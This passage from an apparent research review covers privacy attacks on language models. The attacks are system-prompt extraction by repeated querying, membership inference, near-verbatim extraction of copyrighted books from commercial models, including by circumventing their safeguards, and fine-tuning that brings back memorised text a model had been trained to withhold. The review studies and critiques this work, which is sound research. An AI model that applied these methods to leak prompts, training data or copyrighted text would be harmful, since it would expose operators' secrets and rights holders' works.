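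One answer can then contain the whole prompt, but a model may invent a plausible one, so the attacker repeats the query to check whether the copy is real. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a classifier that used the agreement among many answers to estimate whether a given copy was genuine. Its high-confidence predictions were correct more than 90% of the time on most models.

Models without chat training are especially prone to repeating their prompts. On Llama 2, the best direct request recovered 64.5% of the conversational prompts exactly, while Nazir and colleagues' inverter recovered 35.4%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models in *Just Ask* and reported that commercial systems still disclose their prompts. The true prompts were secret, so they judged success mainly by whether separate attempts agreed.

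Prompts can also leak through the timing of a model's answers, which a later section covers.

### Measuring the leak against the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the number of bits leaked per query. They tested this on system prompt extraction, jailbreaking (getting models to break their safety rules), and relearning (recovering text that a model had been made to forget). For system prompts, they used 1,000 test cases in each of five runs and counted a reconstruction as a success at a ROUGE-L score of 0.80. They stopped each attack after 2,000 queries.

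One study compared two kinds of attacker. An adaptive attacker revises each request in light of the previous reply, while a non-adaptive one keeps rewording a fixed request until something works. The study tested both on four interfaces, which showed the answer alone or the answer with token scores, the model's written reasoning, or both. Across the tasks, adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred when they also saw scores, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning.

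Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the leak, both on logarithmic scales. If the two are inversely proportional, the slope is −1, and ten times the leak cuts the queries to a tenth. Across the seven models, the slopes lay between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attackers. They lay between −0.32 and 0.26 for non-adaptive attackers, so a larger leak made little difference to these attackers, who never used the extra information.

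The evidence for system prompts is thinner than these slopes suggest, because each published slope is an average over the three tasks, with no separate figure for system prompts. According to the setup description, two of the seven models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, were used only for jailbreaking, but the table of slopes labels their results as three-task averages too. The 2,000-query limit also kept the experiment from testing the relationship for weaker leaks that need more queries.

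The experiment measured leakage by training neural networks to estimate the mutual information between a reply and a label recording whether the attack succeeded. The label holds at most one bit, while a system prompt may hold thousands. The results support a relationship between this measure and the number of queries, but they do not show how many bits of the prompt's wording each reply reveals.

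### Where the stated minimum fails

The theory behind the experiment makes a stronger claim. According to Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I queries,

where I is the largest leak that any one query can give. At an error rate of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64 bits.

If the secret is one bit, with both values equally likely, and the model states it truthfully when asked, each answer leaks one bit. A single query is then enough to recover the secret, but the formula gives a minimum of seven.

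The formula also fails for weak signals. In the earlier example of 50% against 51%, it gives a minimum of about 92,000 queries, but plain counting needs only about 54,000 and the sequential test averages about 22,500. At an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of about 276,000 queries, but counting needs only 226,000.

The error is in one step of the proof. By Fano's inequality, the uncertainty left after an attack is at least the secret's original uncertainty minus the information collected. For a yes-or-no secret at 1% error, at most 0.08 bits can remain, which gives the earlier floor of 0.92 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that the uncertainty left is also less than log₂(1/ε). They then conclude that the attacker must collect at least log₂(1/ε) bits, which doesn't follow, because log₂(1/ε) is only an upper limit on what remains unknown.

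Their paper also derives a version for secrets with K equally likely values, and that one is sound:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂K − 1] / I.

For a yes-or-no secret, K is 2 and the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality gives no minimum. At an error rate of 1%, it implies the original formula only if the secret has at least about 211 possible values. For much larger secrets, the original formula is true, but the minimum it gives is far too low. For the random 200-token prompt described earlier, the sound inequality shows that the attacker must collect at least about 3,270 of the prompt's 3,300 bits, roughly 490 times the 6.64 bits in the original formula. The number of bits needed to recover a whole prompt depends far more on the size of the secret than on the error rate.

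Kaneko and Baldwin also prove that a sequential test needs at most about log₂(1/ε)/I queries. In the proof, they treat the leak per query as equal to the average rise in the attacker's running score, but the two are different. In the example, the score rises by 0.00029 bits per answer, four times the leak of 0.000072, so the test needs only about a quarter as many queries as their formula gives.

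The inverse relationship still holds after these corrections. For the yes-or-no secret at an error rate of 1%, no method can succeed with fewer than about 0.92/I queries, and the sequential test needs about 1.6/I on average. Both figures double when the leak per query, I, halves, so the leak is a reasonable measure for comparing two interfaces. But the formula is not a safe basis for a query limit. If an operator relied on the figure of 92,000 and capped each user at 50,000 queries, an attacker using the sequential test would on average finish with more than half the allowance unused.

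## Membership inference: a weak signal about single training texts

A single training text affects a model's answers much less than a hidden prompt does, because the prompt influences every answer given under it, while the text may have influenced the weights only once. Membership inference tries to detect the text's faint effect. The attacker already has the text and wants to know only whether it was in the training data, which is one bit of information. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that published statistics could reveal whether a database included a particular person's genome. Copyright owners now hope to use similar tests to show that a company trained a model on their work.

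### The trace a text leaves

During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The model's surprise at a text, or loss, is the average of −ln(probability) over the text's tokens. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its surprise would be (0.69 + 2.30 + 1.61)/3, or about 1.54 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Each adjustment lowers the model's surprise at the text that caused it, and later training on other texts undoes much of the change but usually not all of it.

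Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much remains. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order in which the model processed it. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training, with the chosen documents replacing 0.135% of the original tokens, and used the institute's own run, which didn't include those documents, for comparison.

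When the model trained once on documents it had not seen before, its loss fell by 0.0221 nats per token more on those documents than on their paired documents. This difference makes each token about 2% more probable on average.

Some texts are much more predictable than others, whether or not the model was trained on them. A model might average 2 nats of surprise per token on a legal form it has never processed and 4 on a poem from its training data. The simplest attack labels every text whose surprise falls below some cutoff as training data, so with a cutoff of 3 it would get both wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of attacks that use one cutoff for all texts.

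### Comparing a text with itself

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, gives each text its own baseline. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it for machine learning models in general. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them train on the text and half do not. The attacker measures the text's surprise under every reference model, fits one bell curve to each half, and checks which curve better fits the surprise under the target model. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at that point:

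Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s), where s is the surprise under the target model.

Suppose a text's surprise is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.95 under models trained with it and 3.00 under models trained without it, and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the text's surprise under the target model is 2.93, that value is about 2.5 times as likely if the model was trained with the text as if it wasn't. An attacker who started from even odds should be 71% sure that the text is a member. That is far from proof, since about 8% of models trained without the text would have a surprise of 2.93 or less.

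If the curves are accurate, no other test based on the same measurement can catch more members at the same rate of false alarms.

### Two ways to score an attack

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack catches when the cutoff is high enough to flag only, say, 1% of non-members.

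Two attacks can have the same AUC and differ on the stricter measure, as in this example with three members and three non-members.

| | Members' scores | Non-members' scores | AUC | Members caught with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 9, 6, 3 | 8, 4, 2 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| Attack B | 8, 7, 6 | 9, 5, 4 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

In both cases the member scores higher than the non-member in six of the nine possible pairings. Attack B cannot identify any member without also flagging a non-member, because its highest score belongs to a non-member. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should report results at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less, where LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

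In the OLMo experiment, comparing the model with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that cutoff, 79% of the flagged documents are members if half the candidates are members, but fewer than 1% are if only 0.2% of the candidates are members. The attack did much better on short Stack Exchange posts, catching 52% of the members when these posts had their own cutoff.

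### LiRA on language models

Training reference models takes so much compute that researchers long tested only weaker attacks on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger kind in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. The largest training set had more than 20 billion tokens. Each attack used 128 reference models. In the main experiment, each model made one pass over the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for its size.

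| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing at every size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes and could not fully explain why the results were uneven. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

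Membership inference worked better when models trained on the same texts repeatedly. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes. But large training runs commonly make only one pass, so we can learn little about typical models from these figures. Even for the training texts that LiRA identified most confidently, the researchers could not extract them with any realistic number of attempts. The next section covers this gap between identifying a text and extracting it.

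These results are close to a best case for the attacker. An outsider attacking a single deployed model usually cannot train reference models, a situation *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls one-round membership inference. The attack also needs the probability of each token in a text the attacker supplies. The strongest commercial models mostly do not return these probabilities, so the tests in this section all used models whose weights the researchers had.

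### Why asking again does not help

A finished model's weights don't change, so it gives a text essentially the same probability every time. An attacker therefore learns nothing new by reading that probability again, whereas each new sampled answer in the counting attack adds information. An outsider who sees only sampled text could estimate the probability with many queries, but would learn no more than someone who read it once.

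Uncertainty about membership comes from both the training run and the text. Training the same model on the data in a different order would have slightly changed the probability it assigns to the text, and no query can reveal what that probability would have been. Hayes and colleagues estimated the probability that LiRA would correctly identify each member. That probability was close to 50% for many texts, and its standard deviation averaged 14 percentage points. A different random seed could therefore change whether LiRA identifies the same text as a member.

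Scoring more of a long text helps only up to a point. In the OLMo experiment, the first 16 tokens of an arXiv paper gave an AUC of 0.587, and the first 4,096 gave 0.726. Adding the rest of the paper raised it by only 0.003. Scoring more tokens averages out the random variation between them, but not the variation between documents. Banaei and colleagues estimate that token noise causes only 9% of the variance for arXiv papers, so extra length could not remove the other 91%. For short Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, token noise causes 45%, so extra length would help more.

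### Pooling documents

An attacker can average out the variation between documents by testing whether a collection of them, rather than a single text, was in the training data. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers kept part of the dataset out of training. They combined ten simple measures, such as surprise, into one score per paragraph. They then compared all the scores from a document or collection with scores from texts known to be outside the training data.

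| AUC for | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The square law for weak signals roughly explains the last row, with documents taking the place of queries. If scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.528 means that the average scores of members and non-members differ by about 0.10 standard deviations. Averaging 500 such documents multiplies the gap by √500, or about 22, to 2.2 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.73 for Hacker News and 0.90 for Wikipedia, a little above the measured values. The Hacker News result is unreliable because it varied widely between runs.

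Pooling works only if the individual texts carry some signal. Puerto and colleagues found that it required an AUC above about 0.51 on single paragraphs. For GitHub code, pooling even 500 documents gave an AUC of only 0.497.

The number of documents an attacker needs also depends on the reference model. Banaei and colleagues compared several reference models and calculated how many matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the collection with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

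| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | not given |
| The published version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

No real attacker has an exact twin of the target model, but a model retrained with the data in a different order works almost as well. Training one requires the operator's data mixture, which most companies keep secret.

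Repeating a text in the training data also strengthens the signal, although repeating queries does not. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers several times, the drop in surprise grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. These rates are rough because they had only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy.

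A systematic difference between the collection and the comparison texts does not average out. After the insertions, arXiv papers excluded from training also became more predictable, by 0.0421 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 nats per token that a paper gained from its own inclusion. If an auditor compared 13 of the excluded papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test would wrongly report them as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and testing more papers would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

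### Test sets that give away the answer

The same problem undermined much of the early evidence that these attacks work on language models. Companies rarely say which texts they left out of training, so researchers often used old texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. One popular test set, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so an attack can succeed on it by recognising an article's date.

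In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without querying the target model. On WikiMIA, it identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack that queried the model.

Random splits can also go wrong when developers remove duplicates only from the training half of a dataset, as *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes. A rare document with two copies loses one if both are in the training half, but keeps both if they are in the held-out half. The halves therefore differ, and word counts alone distinguished them with AUCs of up to 0.86 on some splits.

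Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the Pythia models' shuffled training data at one point in training. They treated data processed before that point as members and data processed after it as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model then did no better than chance, as they should. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion weights also did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

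*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion weights. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary, and the best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems raised that average because they were much easier to detect than other data. Banaei and colleagues point out that the texts were not matched by difficulty, which may also explain part of the gap between 0.68 and their own 0.566. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

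In November 2026 Baidoo and Diboo, in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, asked researchers to stop relying on accuracy and AUC. They want papers to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% or less, and to draw members and non-members from the same period. The case for this is strong, though Carlini, Chien and colleagues had already asked for reporting at low false-positive rates in 2021.

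Baidoo and Diboo's proposed replacement for AUC, a single combined score, is less convincing. As printed, it averages an attack's ratings over members and non-members together. On a balanced test set, an attack that rated every text 0.9 would score higher than one that rated members near 1 and non-members near 0, which would average about 0.5. They acknowledge that researchers may prefer to keep AUC because it is familiar and makes results easier to compare.

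### Replies to the sceptics

Puerto and colleagues reply that the negative results come from testing passages that are too short. Most attacks used no more than a few hundred tokens, while copyright disputes concern whole articles, books and archives. Their results on collections of documents support this, although the method needs texts from the same source that are known not to be in the training data.

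Two studies, by Hayes and colleagues and by Banaei and colleagues, answer the objection about test sets more directly. Both assigned texts to training at random, so neither date nor style could reveal which texts were used, and both still found a signal. Wang and colleagues' null result therefore shows that the attacks they tested are weak, not that training leaves no trace. But for most single documents, neither experiment supports a confident claim that the document was used in training. Banaei and colleagues suggest that papers reporting only AUC should describe their findings as evidence about collections of documents.

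A third reply is that the evidence is stronger inside the model. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes changing the weights slightly to make a text less probable, then measuring how the model's internal values shift. It reports much better results than attacks based on output probabilities. However, the method needs the weights, and the researchers tested it on models they had fine-tuned to memorise the members. Their non-members were questions about events after the model's training or questions with wrong answers, so the attack may partly be detecting unfamiliar or false statements, the same weakness the sceptics found in earlier tests.

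Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a sound proof of training needs a different design. For example, a data owner can plant a random string, called a canary, before anyone collects the data. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and publishes it on a web page. If a model never trained on the page, the published string has only a 1% chance of being among the ten of the 1,000 that are least surprising to the model. The 999 unused strings provide a fair comparison without any reference model. The method cannot settle disputes about texts already in a dataset, because the owner has to act before the training run.

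## Training text and whole books drawn out of production models

Language models learn some training passages so well that they can reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. An outsider who extracts one of these passages gets the text itself, whereas most training texts leave only the faint trace used in membership inference.

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words, and a model is very unlikely to match that many by luck unless the text is formulaic. Because the tester must already have the document, the test measures how much a model could leak, not how easily someone without the document could find the leaked text.

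Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The output is the same every time, so each passage either passes or fails. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that this test misses. The open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 49 of the passage's 50 positions and second at the other, where greedy decoding picked the wrong token and never returned to the text. When the model drew each token at random from the 40 most likely, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, or about once every six attempts.

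### A small chance and many attempts

Suppose a model produces a certain passage once in 10,000 samples. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p_z, reaching an overall probability p takes

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z) attempts.

| Attempts | Chance that the passage has appeared |
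|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 23,000 | 90% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A passage that the model is ten times less likely to produce needs ten times as many attempts, because one success is enough. In the counting attacks, a signal ten times weaker needed a hundred times as many queries, because the attacker had to average out noise. But the attacker learns almost nothing from failed attempts, and someone who doesn't already know the passage has to pick it out from 23,000 different answers. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is easy for some secrets, such as phone and credit card numbers, which an attacker can check elsewhere.

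The chance of extracting a passage in a single attempt falls quickly with its length. If a model gives every token of a passage a probability of about 83%, it reproduces a 50-token passage roughly once in 10,000 attempts and a 100-token passage roughly once in 100 million.

Hayes and colleagues applied the formula to 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which was part of the Pythia models' training data. One pass through a model gives the probability of every token, and multiplying these gives the chance of extraction per attempt, so they didn't need to sample thousands of answers.

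| Model | Extractable by the greedy test | Extractable with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.1% | 16.1% |

The sampler picks only from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so it can never produce a passage that contains a token outside that set, however many attempts a user makes. For a user with only a few attempts, the greedy test can overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails with a 50% chance of appearing reached the rate from the greedy test.

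Hayes and colleagues also checked whether so many attempts would produce matches by accident. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails that the model had not trained on. Most of the matches therefore reflect memorisation, though the memorised text may be of little interest. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), typical matches from several open models included software licences, coding exercises, publishers' front matter and Bible passages.

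### From ChatGPT to whole novels

The standard test works poorly on chat models, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues still got ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to print training text with odd prompts unrelated to that text. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only strings of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a collection OpenAI had probably used. The longest string had slightly more than 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

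Whereas Nasr and colleagues collected whatever text the model printed, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 specific books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose mainly books that the open model Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and had it continue the text in instalments. They had to circumvent safeguards on two of the models.

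They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order and in almost exact passages of at least 100 words. The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Requests to continue | Cost of these requests | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
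| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 |

If the book is roughly 80,000 words long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned about 160 words of it per request. Each answer continued where the last one stopped, so nearly every answer added new text, unlike the answers to repeated questions about a single fact.

Most other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books. Two of these, the Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*, are still in copyright in the United States. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of them could continue it.

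Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive procedure that supplied the opening of every chapter recovered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's copy of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but contained long repeated stretches. GPT-4.1 reproduced nothing from *A Game of Thrones* by this measure, although it retold scenes with the same characters.

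Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Memorised text behind a refusal

A model that refuses to recite a book may still have it stored in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* with 81 copyrighted books on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into prose, an ordinary task for a writing assistant, then gave them summaries of scenes from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

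In one study, researchers sampled 100 answers per scene and counted every word of the book that fell inside a match of five words or more. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers covered 7.4% of a book on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models tested covered an average of 48.5% of books by other authors, and the highest coverage was around 90%.

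These percentages are much less impressive than those for near-verbatim recall, because most of the matches were short. Among the books by other authors, 77% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, so these long matches covered roughly 3% of the average book. But a few books came out in long passages. Matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

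The better evidence for hidden memorisation comes from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published its weights from before and after training it to follow instructions. The earlier version covered 92% of a test book, with matches of up to 2,680 words. Instruction training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect on the commercial models, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories did little. The fine-tuning seems to have made text already in the weights extractable again.

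The researchers also argue that the models learned from complete books, not from excerpts on the web. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two web collections totalling 8 trillion tokens, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation. A stronger reason to suspect that the models were trained on complete copies is that 80 of the 81 books appear in known pirated collections.

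All the commercial models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from the percentages how much current models would reproduce.

### Court rulings on memorised text

Courts have begun to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics because ChatGPT had reproduced them. It held that the outputs also infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed. The same month, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, on the ground that the model doesn't store its training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, co-written by a copyright scholar, suggests that the London court might have ruled differently if it had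 seen evidence of copies in the weights.

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. It treated memorisation inside the model as a reproduction separate from the outputs. The songs included "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music inexactly.

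In the United States, two federal judges ruled in June 2025 that training Anthropic's and Meta's models on books was fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors in both cases had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. Judges in New York have let some claims against OpenAI and Microsoft over their models' outputs go forward. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, a California judge seemed open at a hearing to the view that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude are fair use, but that was not a ruling.

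Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that no American court has yet decided whether the model itself is a copy. They expect courts to find that a model is a copy of a work only where extracting that work is straightforward, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under such a rule, the number of attempts an extraction takes could decide a case. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases, but he had no clients as of July 2026.

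### A security rating for passages

Cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it, so 128-bit security means that breaking it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues rate language model interfaces the same way. An interface is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ attempts on average to make it output any passage of l tokens from that set.

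The value b is the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of attempts, which is one divided by the chance of success per attempt. The passage that appears once in 10,000 samples has a b of 13.3, and one that comes out every time has a b of 0. A collection's rating is that of its weakest passage, so a collection with a million passages rated 40 and one rated 3 has a rating of 3.

The definition assumes an attacker who wants one particular passage. If each of a million passages takes a trillion attempts to extract, an attacker who would accept any of them may get one after about a million attempts. In general, a collection of M passages can lose up to log₂M bits of security in this way.

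To estimate b, Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose the best decoding settings for each token. If the correct token is the model's third choice, the attacker can restrict sampling to the top three and raise the temperature until they are about equally likely, which produces the correct token a third of the time. No setting can do better, because two other tokens always score at least as high. Multiplying these fractions over all positions gives an upper bound on the chance of success per attempt. For the Pythia passage with a single second-ranked token, the bound is 50%, compared with a chance of 16.2% under ordinary sampling and zero under greedy decoding.

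No real attacker could choose settings this well, since that requires knowing every correct token's rank in advance. The estimate therefore overstates what an attacker could extract by tuning the decoding settings. But it may understate what better prompts could extract, because it assumes that the text preceding a passage is the best prompt for it. Liu and colleagues tested prompts that took hundreds of times more queries to construct and found that they did barely better, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

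A rating also depends on the chosen passage length, l. If every token has a probability of about 83%, b is 13.3 for a 50-token passage but only 2.7 for ten tokens, so a model with a good rating for long passages can still leak a phone number. The rating also covers only the model the company tested. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model would have to rate the fine-tuned versions too, because fine-tuned models released much more text in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

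### Why membership tests can't stand in for extraction tests

Liu and colleagues argue that a low risk of membership inference doesn't guarantee a low risk of extraction, or the reverse. A membership test measures how much training on a text changed the text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. A model could therefore pass a membership test and still be open to extraction, although many developers use these tests to check for leaks and assume that passing rules extraction out.

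A text can be easy to extract even when a correct membership test finds no sign that the model trained on it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on some of the Enron emails, and the model could also easily reproduce some passages from emails they had held out. Form emails and standard notices are so predictable that a model can complete them without having trained on those copies.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a model, doesn't prevent this either. Suppose a privacy guarantee is so strict that no membership test can be right more than 52.5% of the time. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a passage that the model would have a 90% chance of producing without the passage's document in its training data could still have up to a 91% chance with it. Their proof compares only the upper limits on the two risks, so it shows only that such cases are possible,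 but the held-out emails show that they do happen.

The OLMo 2 experiment described earlier is an example of the reverse. Training once on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, which multiplies the probability of a 50-token passage by about three. If the model's average surprise is 2.5 nats per token, it still has only about a one in 10⁵⁴ chance of generating that passage. Yet an auditor with a good reference model needed only 14 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data.

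The argument also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks go together. Some membership tests directly measure how probable a text is under the model, and their results tracked fairly well how hard the text was to extract. Others correct for how hard the text is to predict in general, for example by comparing the model with a reference model. This correction makes them better at detecting membership, but their results tracked extraction less closely.

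### Decoding settings and API limits

Liu and colleagues measured how decoding settings affect extraction from Llama 3.1 8B, using about 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages of web text. When sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens, the share of passages that could be extracted levelled off at around 1.5%, even after 100,000 attempts. Greedy decoding beat sampling when the attacker had few attempts and wanted near certainty, but repeating it extracted nothing more. The best cutoff varied by passage, so testing one fixed setting underestimates what an attacker who can change the settings might extract.

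An operator who fixes the decoding settings can therefore make some passages impossible to extract, but no fixed settings protect every passage. Greedy decoding would never have produced the Pythia passage, because one of its tokens was ranked second, but it produces a passage every time if all the tokens are ranked first.

In Liu and colleagues' estimate, extraction also takes more attempts when an API shows fewer token probabilities, because an attacker can tune the settings only for tokens that the API lists among the most likely. They tested this together with training-based defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using passages from a collection of books. Within about 4.3 billion attempts (b = 32), 20% of the passages were extractable from the original model. Instruction training, followed by further training that discouraged verbatim copying, reduced the share to 0.4%. Shortening the API's list as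 well reduced it to 0.03%.

Even at that threshold, the attacker would need about 50 days at 1,000 queries per second for a single passage, so the result is most relevant to weakly memorised text. Hiding probabilities protects strongly memorised text much less. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel from three of the four commercial models without seeing any log-probabilities.

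## Fine-tuning data recovered from customised models

Most fine-tuning examples pair an instruction, such as a patient's question, with the response the company wants. A few thousand pairs are often enough to adapt a model, and experts may have written them by hand.

Such a small set is more exposed than pre-training text. A 1,000-word page is a billionth of a trillion-word pre-training set, and the model usually processes it once. One pair is a five-thousandth of a 5,000-pair fine-tuning set, and the model usually goes through the set several times. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training weakens its effects. And when the base model is public, an outsider can compare the model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, describe the shift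 in these probabilities as a strong signal of what the data contained.

### Following the points where answers diverge

Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied an attacker who has all or part of either the instruction or the response in a training pair and wants the other. They first tried the simplest attack, which was to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on a popular instruction dataset and then give it 10,000 of the same instructions. None of its answers exactly matched the training responses, and the average BLEU score was 14.6 out of 100.

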